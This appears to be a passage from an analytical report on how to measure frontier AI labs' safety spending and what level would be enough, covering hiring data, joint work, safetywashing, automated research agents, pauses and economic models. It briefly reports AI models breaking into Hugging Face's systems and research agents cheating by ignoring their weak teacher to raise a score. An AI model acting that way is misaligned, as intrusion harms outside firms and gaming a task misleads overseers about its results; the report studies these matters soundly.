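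The newsletter found the most safety openings at Anthropic and reported that OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly hiring. The second finding is doubtful. In August 2026, *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the job-board tracker FirstIn, showed that OpenAI had first posted an opening for an alignment researcher two years earlier. That posting should have been online when the newsletter article was published, apparently at the end of 2025.

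### Openings and staff

Job openings are a bad measure of staff. OpenAI's advertisement for a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training" had been open for more than three years. FirstIn suggests that roles left open this long have very high standards, poor pay or nobody willing to take them, but a lab may also leave one advertisement up permanently and hire several people through it. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

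A job opening may be for a replacement rather than a new position. If OpenAI advertised to replace the three safety researchers it dismissed in October, it would have three more safety openings, but filling them all would only restore its earlier number of staff. A safety team can also grow without any openings if the lab recruits privately or moves its own engineers into safety.

Even accurate figures on new hires would be a poor guide to the whole workforce, because most staff joined earlier. For example, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as AI agents did more of the work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account, reported that since March 2025 entry-level staff had fallen from nearly 30% of technical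 hires to 9%, but only from about 21% of headcount to 14%.

The same arithmetic would apply to safety staff. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 5% of them in safety, and hires 1,000 more, 2% of them for safety. Safety's share of staff would fall only to 4.5%, so someone who looked only at job postings would greatly overstate the decline.

Job postings may also become less informative about how much research a team does, because AI agents are doing more of the work. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour employees worked.

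Epoch AI's archive could still be used more narrowly, by reading the safety job advertisements, sorting them by a fixed definition and counting how many new ones each lab posts every month. A sustained fall in new safety postings while general research hiring continued would be a reason to ask the lab what had changed.

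## What do the estimates leave out?

Most of the estimates so far start with people, projects or computing power labelled as safety. They miss safety work labelled as something else and include some work that a lab would have done anyway. Unpublished capabilities work makes safety's share of publications look too high, but other omissions make a lab's safety effort look too small.

### Part-time and embedded staff

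The part-time safety workers missing from the field survey are probably in product, infrastructure and training teams. At OpenAI, this group must have grown in the weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards took "substantial engineering work". Engineers isolated programs that run model-written code, restricted internet access and removed vulnerable shared services. The company also improved its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, to detect and discourage unsafe actions.

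OpenAI did not say how many people this took. If 300 engineers each spent six weeks on it, they put in about 35 person-years (300 × 6 ÷ 52), more than twice the field survey's 15 FTEs for the company. Most of that work is security engineering, which belongs only in a broad count, though the new training methods could more reasonably be included in a narrow one.

Headcounts can also overstate safety research when members of a safety team do other work. If 40 safety researchers each spend a quarter of their time helping to launch products, they contribute only 30 FTEs to safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe a related habit they call "safety by association," in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

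The estimates probably omit more safety work than they wrongly include, because far more people work outside the safety teams than on them. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff and 4,300 others, 1% of the others' time is equivalent to 43 full-time employees.

### Three ways to divide joint work

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on training its models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. The safety team proposed the project because attackers could use such instructions to take over AI agents. Business customers also want this protection, and the product division would have paid for the whole project if the safety team hadn't. Managers think the safety and commercial benefits are about equal.

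The lab also spends $50 million on work that is purely safety and $850 million on work that is purely capabilities.

| Rule | Safety's part of the $100 million | Ratio of capabilities to safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| By purpose | $100 million | 5.7 to 1 |
| By benefit | $50 million | 9 to 1 |
| By what the lab would have spent anyway | $0 | 19 to 1 |

Dividing research by purpose is easiest because project proposals usually state an aim. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a definition of this kind, which counts a project as safety research if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI. That covers all harms, so a narrow count would need to specify a narrower aim. The rule is also easy to manipulate, since the same project would have counted as $0 of safety spending if the product division had written the proposal.

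Dividing a project's cost by benefit requires putting a dollar value on a lower risk of catastrophe, and people disagree enormously about that value. Managers who valued the safety benefit of a $100 million project at three times the commercial one would count $75 million as safety spending. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable" and proposes a measurable test instead. A fund would pay only for projects whose results had a low enough correlation with general capability. If the test were used for accounting, either all $100 million or none of it would count as safety spending, because a project either passes or fails.

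The spent-anyway rule is the best one for judging what a lab gives up for safety. Ren and colleagues express a similar idea in writing that safety research should improve models "beyond the standard development trajectory". But nobody can observe what a lab would otherwise have done. And if customers start demanding a protection, the lab's counted safety spending falls under this rule even though the protection is as good as before.

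Whether to count joint work that the company would have done anyway could greatly change the estimate for Anthropic, which is $850 million a year, including $720 million of compute. If half of that compute goes to such work, excluding it lowers the estimate to $490 million, or from 2.5% of operating expenses to 1.4%. The half is only an illustration, because Anthropic did not publish this kind of breakdown with its 6% figure.

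### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Ren and colleagues tried to replace arguments about joint work with measurement. They scored the capabilities of 26 chat models by averaging each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. They then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the capabilities and safety rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

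| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusal of harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
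| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top four in the table were hardly distinct from capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. A lab could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

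The choice of metric could decide the result. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another calibration measure, without that component, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

Ren and colleagues counted benchmarks, and some benchmarks guide far more work than others, so their result doesn't mean that half of safety spending is capabilities spending. It does cast doubt on the largest group of the labs' safety papers, the 31 out of 80 on better use of human feedback, because benchmarks of human preferences were among those that tracked capability.

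The study's 2024 models are now old, and readers questioned its method. In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, one reader pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and have had more safety work, which could by itself produce a correlation. Another thought the slope mattered more, because a lab can't advertise a benchmark score that barely changes as capability rises, even if the two are closely correlated. One of the researchers replied that the correlations were a starting point, did not prove causation and might not hold for later models.

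Later studies found a weaker connection between capability and safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concluded that capability and safety gains were only partly correlated, and that safety training had helped more than general progress would predict.

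Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at practical tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the safety tests to about 40 models, the correlations changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. Two other results, from a pair of safety benchmarks, seemed to show a trade-off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they tested 18.

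These correlations are too unstable to use for deciding which projects count as safety spending, because the proposed fund could accept a project after testing one set of models and reject it after testing another. The correlations are still a good reason not to count a project as safety research just because its benchmark has "safety" in the description.

### AI systems that do research

Headcounts also leave out the work of AI agents. In *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude studied how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

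The 800 hours equal 20 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. A headcount would include the people who ran the experiment but not those hours.

Anthropic released a larger experiment in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten failures in small models, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers who supplied ideas for comparison earned $150 an hour. At those rates, the full 2,400 agent-hours would cost about $9,600, plus the cost of chips for training, and the same number of human hours would cost $360,000.

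But an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed any, but their winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the humans could not revise theirs. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. In the earlier experiment, some agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Researchers caught this, but such checks take human time.

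OpenAI expects agents to work on both safety and capabilities. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company reported that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that an automated AI researcher could also do safety or alignment research.

Agents have already changed ordinary engineering. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. More code does not mean proportionally more research, but the headcount of capabilities staff understates their output too.

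The effect of agents on the ratio depends on whose output they increase more. The hypothetical lab with 75 safety researchers and 1,425 others has a ratio of 19 to 1. If agents double the safety researchers' output and quadruple that of the others, the effective ratio is 38 to 1. If they quadruple the safety researchers' output and double that of the others, it is 9.5 to 1.

The gap has more likely widened. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score and warned that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems, which are harder to hand to an agent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition also pushes labs to devote most human and AI labour to capabilities. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of models.

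Safety's share of research compute is a better measure here, because it can include the chips that run the agents.

### Pauses and delayed releases

The estimates also leave out what a lab gives up when it delays a product or stops using some of its chips for safety reasons. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run on hold.

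The pause was only partial, and much of the work resumed within weeks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, reported that the company had restarted a large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed the release of Astra, the model OpenAI had judged capable of critical cyberattacks, by "a certain number of weeks".

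OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. At the $25 billion a year assumed earlier for its research compute, two weeks of compute cost about $960 million. If the pause left a quarter of those chips idle, about $240 million of compute went unused, more than the $200 million a year that 200 safety staff would cost at $1 million each. The figure could be far lower if OpenAI found other uses for the chips, or higher if it lost customers because of the delay.

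Customers also bear some of the burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Any resulting lost sales would not appear in a safety budget, and the monitoring overhead may not either.

Counting these costs raises the estimate of OpenAI's safety effort, but they are an imperfect measure of commitment. Some of them came from cleaning up after a failure, and a company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems would probably have paused something for legal and commercial reasons alone. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, an Axios report from August 2026, says that Anthropic considered such a pause unnecessary because its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. If Anthropic was right, the safer lab had lower costs of this kind. Its claim should be treated with some caution,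 since Axios also noted that every major lab had recently reported cyber incidents.

A pause can raise safety's share of compute without any new safety work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its more secure systems first, while many other workloads waited. If safety normally uses 6% of a lab's research compute and the lab pauses a fifth of the rest, safety's share of the compute still in use rises to 7.4%.

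### Quality, access and authority

Two labs could spend the same amount on safety and get very different results. Anthropic tried its agents' best weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the approach may still work. A budget would show the same $18,000 whether the method made Claude safer or worked only on small models.

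An FTE count gives safety researchers the same weight regardless of which models they can access, although access affects what they can learn. Anthropic uses open-weights models, which anyone can download, for all the projects in its Fellows programme for safety researchers. The Fellows could use Claude as a research assistant, but the models they trained in the first experiment had at most 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Employees who can train the lab's best model can discover problems that do not occur in small ones.

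The estimates also leave out how much authority safety staff have. Twenty people who can stop a release may prevent more harm than two hundred whose advice management can reject. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

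In August, the framework did require OpenAI to slow work on Astra until suitable safeguards were in place, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, another Axios report from 2026. OpenAI also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that triggers its monitoring system's most urgent alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A record of how often these teams paused work, and how often managers overruled them, would be better evidence of their authority than their size.

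| Omission | True safety effort compared with the estimate | Data that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time and embedded staff | Larger than a count of full-time safety teams | Hours spent on safety in every technical team |
| Safety staff's other duties | Smaller | Hours that safety teams spend on other work |
| Joint work | Smaller if the estimate includes all of it, larger if it includes none | Each project's cost, purpose and likely funding without the safety case |
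| AI agents' research | Larger than a headcount suggests, though safety's share may be smaller | Compute that agents use, by team and purpose |
| Pauses and delayed releases | Larger, except where the lab would have paused anyway | Idle chip-hours, weeks of delay and the reasons for them |
| Quality of the work | Larger or smaller | Independent tests of whether methods work on frontier models |
| Access to the best models | Smaller where researchers lack it | The models that each team can study and train |
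| Authority to stop a release | Larger or smaller | Safety staff's recommendations to stop or delay, and management's decisions |

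## How much safety spending would be enough?

Whether a safety share of 6% is too low depends on the standard used. People have proposed standards based on fixed shares of research budgets or compute, the value of the lives at risk, comparisons with other fields, and the judgement of AI researchers. In dollar terms, the answers range from zero to several trillion a year.

### A third of research budgets

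In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper has 25 signatories, most of them academics. It came out a week before an international AI safety summit (Insurance Journal, 2023), and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

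"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that bigger models alone won't solve the open technical problems, that few people work on many of these problems, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. It also cites estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. These are reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why safety should get a third of AI R&D budgets rather than a fifth or a half. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. A third may simply be the share that the 25 people who wrote the paper could agree on.

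The paper describes a third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is true only if roughly another third goes to work that is neither safety nor capabilities. If the rest all goes to capabilities, capabilities gets twice as much as safety. The proposal also counts work on bias and on defences against AI-enabled attacks as safety, so a lab could meet it while spending very little on loss of control.

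Even when safety is counted broadly, the labs spend far less than a third of their research budgets on it. A third of Anthropic's research budget of $12 billion to $18 billion a year would be $4 billion to $6 billion, roughly five to seven times what the company seems to spend on safety. For the four labs in Olson's count, a third of the $60 billion research compute bill would be $20 billion. That is $18 million for each of the 1,100 people in the whole field, so most of it would have to pay for chips, AI agents or people who do not yet work on safety.

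### What a larger share buys

The extra money may also buy less and less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later risk. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns from studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

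learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling safety's share of this lab's total compute from 5% to 10% would speed up learning by about a fifth. Giving safety a third of the lab's research compute would raise that share to 18.3%, nearly four times the original 5%, and make learning 46% faster than at 5%.

That could still be very valuable. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving compute from customers to safety, with more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement of how much a slower, more careful approach would lower the risk.

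In the model, the benefit of a given safety share also depends on what the lab cuts to make room for it. At the allocation Gan examines most closely, safety compute taken from capabilities research reduces risk by 25% more than the same amount taken from serving customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time, though it also delays better products.

One of Gan's results supports fixed shares. Among the rules Gan tested, a regulator who must choose a constant share before knowing how well safety research works loses little compared with one who knows. This does not hold when safety work also advances capabilities, which may be the usual case because so much of the labs' safety research serves both purposes.

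### Later proposals

Proposals from 2026 mostly concern compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the government could require labs to use some percentage of their compute for outside customers and another percentage for safety research, leaving the rest for capabilities. It notes that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either to study a problem in advance or to monitor models while they run.

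In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capabilities research instead, with independent auditors verifying how labs use their compute. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

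An example they give, with a slightly looser limit, shows how much the denominator matters:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Non-capabilities research rises from about 6% of all research compute to 37%, which would satisfy a one-third rule. But it uses only 11% of the lab's total compute, and its share of research compute rises mostly because capabilities research shrinks. A cap is also harder to meet by relabelling product work as safety, though a lab could still try to mislabel capabilities research.

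IFP, an American think tank, prefers a conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Once a lab passed the threshold, incentives would push its resources towards wider use of AI or research that makes further automation safer. This rule avoids the main weakness of a fixed share, which would require the same proportion from a lab whose models are nearly harmless as from one whose models could cause a catastrophe. But it depends on a reliable measure of danger, and a lab that starts safety research only after crossing the threshold may be too late.

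### The value of the lives at risk

An economist would instead spend until the next dollar no longer buys a dollar's worth of safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the roughly $10 million value that US agencies place on preventing one death. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

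This is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $500 per person a year, and one that removed a thousandth would be worth $5. The optimum therefore depends on how much risk the money removes, and Jones builds this into a simple model. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a risk that strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best division satisfies:

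*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If remaining life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, *v* is about 180. If *η* is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 1.8% of income.

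Jones's fuller answer depends on how he assumes risk responds to spending. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces the optimum to 8.3%, and giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%.

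### The least known quantity

Nobody has measured how far safety spending lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. The table varies this effect while keeping Jones's other baseline values, and uses US GDP of about $29 trillion.

| Yearly spending, for ten years, that would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75% | Optimal yearly spending |
|---|---|
| More than about 42% of GDP | Nothing |
| 31% ($9 trillion) | 7.2% ($2.1 trillion) |
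| 10% ($2.9 trillion), Jones's baseline | 15.8% ($4.6 trillion) |
| 1% ($290 billion) | 5.2% ($1.5 trillion) |
| 0.1% ($29 billion) | 0.9% ($250 billion) |
| 0.01% ($2.9 billion) | 0.12% ($35 billion) |
| 0.001% ($290 million) | 0.015% ($4.5 billion) |

The optimal amount of spending is small if money barely reduces the risk, or if a little money removes most of the risk that can be removed. In the last row, the optimum is not much more than the four labs may already spend.

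Jones's baseline implies that spending $290 billion a year for a decade would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.97%. Anyone who believes that a few thousand good researchers could greatly reduce the risk should reject that baseline and the spending estimates in the trillions that follow from it. The lower rows are at least plausible for research, because labs can reuse a safety method at little cost once someone has discovered it.

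Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP. The optimum was zero in a third of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and between the two in fewer than 2%. So few runs fell in between partly because of the ranges Jones chose. In the simulations, spending a year's GDP removes at most 99% of the removable risk, while the last four rows of the table all assume it removes more.

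The size of the risk matters nearly as much. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers for the probability that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction, and the median answer was 5%. They also cite a study in which skilled forecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. If each figure were the risk over the next decade, optimal spending under Jones's equation would be about 33% of GDP for the first and 5% for the second. But neither group was asked about a single decade. If half of the forecasters' risk falls after the next decade, the remaining 0.19% is below the threshold of about 0.24% under which optimal spending is zero.

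The case for spending much more than today does not depend on concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher government spending on catastrophic risks. But these arguments are about what a society should pay. One per cent of US GDP is nearly five times the four labs' research compute bill, so the labs could not spend that much by reallocating their research budgets. Jones's model also doesn't specify what the money buys, and some of it could go to vaccines or secure software instead of AI research.

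### Comparisons with other fields

Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* looked for a standard in the size of other fields. One compared the 1,100 people in AI safety with the number who work on climate change, to show how "puny" the field was. Another objected that the official definition of green jobs mostly covers work other than research. In reply to the climate comparison, the survey's author offered a list of technical projects:

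| Project | Approximate staff | Compared with 600 technical safety FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo programme | 400,000 | 670 times |
| CERN and its main particle collider | 3,000 on site | 5 times |
| Human genome project | 3,000 | 5 times |
| ITER fusion experiment | 5,000, including 2,000 engineers and scientists | 8 times |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2,000 researchers | 3 times |
| Newton's law of gravitation | 1 | One six-hundredth |

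The author produced these figures with ChatGPT and web search, so they are rough at best. Even if they were exact, the answer would depend on which project is used for comparison. AI safety is tiny compared with Apollo, but it has always had more people than Newton needed. Apollo's total also includes many people who built hardware, so it is closer to a broad count of safety staff than to a count of researchers.

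The author treated Apollo and Newton as extremes and concluded from the others that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. But the list consists almost entirely of famous successes and leaves out projects that failed despite having thousands of good people, so it can't show that a few thousand are enough. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, which is a reason to aim high but doesn't establish how many people would be enough.

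Another approach is to base the target on safety's share of costs in a dangerous industry. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026) says that safety measures often account for 20 to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and proposes the midpoint, 25%, as a target for AI labs' compute. The commitment would start when models reach 205 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles every five points, and admits that this is heavily simplified. On that assumption, danger grows about 150-fold between 169 and 205. A loss the size of the 2026 Binance hack, which ptd puts at $3 billion to $6 billion, would grow to one comparable to the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster.

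The 25% figure is less closely connected to safety research, because a nuclear plant's safety costs include equipment that protects a working reactor, such as emergency cooling. The nearest equivalents at an AI lab are safeguards and monitoring, which belong in a broad count. The share also depends on what regulators demand and what the rest of the plant costs, so it doesn't show that 25% is the right amount even for nuclear power. Medicine has a version of the joint-work problem, because a clinical trial tests both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, often in the same patients.

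Other industries have a safety standard that doesn't specify a share of spending. In the paper that asks for a third of budgets, Bengio and colleagues also want AI developers to make safety cases, as companies do in aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. Regulators set the limits, and the company spends whatever it takes to meet them. A lab could therefore pass with a small budget if its method was cheap and effective, or fail after spending half its compute on safety if it still couldn't control its model. Safety cases are hard to make for AI, however, because current tests can show that a model is dangerous but can't reliably show that it is not.

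### What AI researchers want

Surveys show that most AI researchers want more safety research. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 72% of the 1,580 respondents to the 2024 round of Grace's survey thought safety research should have higher priority. The figure was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68%.

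In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". A respondent who wanted 10% more and one who wanted a hundred times more could both have chosen "more". The question was also about society as a whole, so the answers are little help in deciding how a lab should divide its budget. Most of the 2024 respondents were academics, according to Alexander, and few can have known how much the labs were spending.

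The survey defined safety research as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI, beyond what improvements in capability already achieve, but it did not limit those risks to catastrophes. When asked about possible harms over the next 30 years, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Some of the respondents who want more safety research are therefore probably thinking of harms such as deepfakes rather than catastrophes.

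Grace and colleagues also asked a question closer to loss of control. They described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Support for safety research in general therefore does not imply support for moving a third of a lab's researchers to alignment.

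Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey asks about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, attributes doubts about the survey's reliability to misunderstandings of its method. The dispute matters more for the 5% risk estimate than for the question about priorities, which doesn't mention extinction. A future round could ask respondents to divide a frontier lab's research budget between safety and capabilities, which would at least produce a number to compare with the labs' own figures.

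## Does the gap show that safety research is underprovided?

Research is underprovided when its supply falls below the level at which the benefit to everyone of one more unit equals its cost. People who infer this from the labs' budgets usually reason as follows:

1. Frontier labs spend little on catastrophic-risk safety research compared with what they spend on capabilities work.
2. Most of the benefit of this research goes to people outside the lab that pays for it.
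3. More spending would lower the risk by enough to justify its cost.
4. Labs therefore stop short of the level that would be best for everyone.

The conclusion that safety research is underprovided depends only on the claims about who benefits and what more money would achieve, plus an unstated assumption that labs mostly pursue their own interests. The comparison with capabilities spending does not strengthen the argument.

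### Samuelson's condition

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. A loaf of bread feeds one household, which can compare the price with its own benefit. One unit of a public good benefits everyone at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of everyone's benefits. The best level is the one at which:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

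Each MB is a marginal benefit, the value of one more unit to one of the *n* people in the society. MC is the marginal cost, the cost of that unit.

A lower risk of catastrophe fits the definition of a public good well, because nobody can sell it to some people and withhold it from their neighbours, but safety methods fit less well, because a lab can keep them secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, suggests that a lab might do so because corporate customers value reliability, which would make being the only safe lab profitable. Secrecy raises the lab's reward for doing the research but wastes much of the research's value, since rivals must rediscover the method or do without it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons with climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how well the public-good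 framework suits advanced AI.

### A lab that receives 1% of the benefit

Suppose a single lab does all the safety research. Once it has spent *x* million dollars, the next dollar is worth 1,000 ÷ *x* dollars to everyone combined. The lab receives 1% of that through sales, reputation and fewer accidents.

| Spending so far | Value of the next dollar to everyone | Value of the next dollar to the lab |
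|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | $10 |
| $10 million | $100 | $1 |
| $100 million | $10 | 10 cents |
| $1 billion | $1 | 1 cent |

The lab stops spending at $10 million, where another dollar would earn it exactly a dollar. That dollar would be worth $100 to the world but only about a millionth of a cent to each of 8 billion people, so no individual has a reason to pay for it. Samuelson's condition holds at $1 billion, where another dollar would bring the world exactly a dollar in benefits. Raising spending from $10 million to $1 billion would cost $990 million and bring about $4.6 billion in benefits, so the world loses about $3.6 billion because the lab stops early.

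The best level is 100 times the lab's level only because of how quickly the benefits shrink in this example. If the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to *x* raised to the power *a*, then:

best level ÷ lab's level = (1 ÷ lab's share of the benefit)^(1/*a*)

In the table, *a* is 1. If *a* were 4 and the lab still stopped at $10 million, the best level would be only about $32 million. Knowing the lab's exact share of the benefit is therefore not enough to calculate the size of the shortfall.

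Leaders who care about other people would spend more, a possibility that matters for a company such as Anthropic, whose legal form requires it to balance profit against a public purpose. If leaders valued each dollar of benefit to outsiders at ten cents, the lab would spend $109 million, only about a ninth of the best level.

Adding labs doesn't increase total spending if they can all use one another's results. Suppose four labs each receive 1% of the benefit. Once they have spent $10 million between them, none has a reason to spend more, so together they spend no more than the single lab did. If they agreed to fund the research jointly, they would take account of 4% of the benefit and spend $40 million.

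### Why the ratio is weak evidence

Capabilities spending appears nowhere in that calculation. Adding it shows that the same ratio can go with a large shortfall or none:

| Safety spending | Capabilities spending | Ratio of capabilities to safety | Shortfall in safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | 100 to 1 | $990 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | 1 to 1 | $990 million |
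| $1 billion | $100 billion | 100 to 1 | None |

A low safety share could mean that safety research is underprovided, but it could also mean that good safety research costs far less than training runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects on open-weights models. OpenAI would spend $50,000 in about a minute at the $25 billion a year assumed earlier for its research compute. If all worthwhile safety projects were this small, a lab could fund them all and still have a tiny safety share. Some projects need far more compute, so low costs can explain only part of the gap.

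A high safety share would not rule out underprovision either. A lab could spend half its budget on safety and still spend too little on it, as in the second row of the table.

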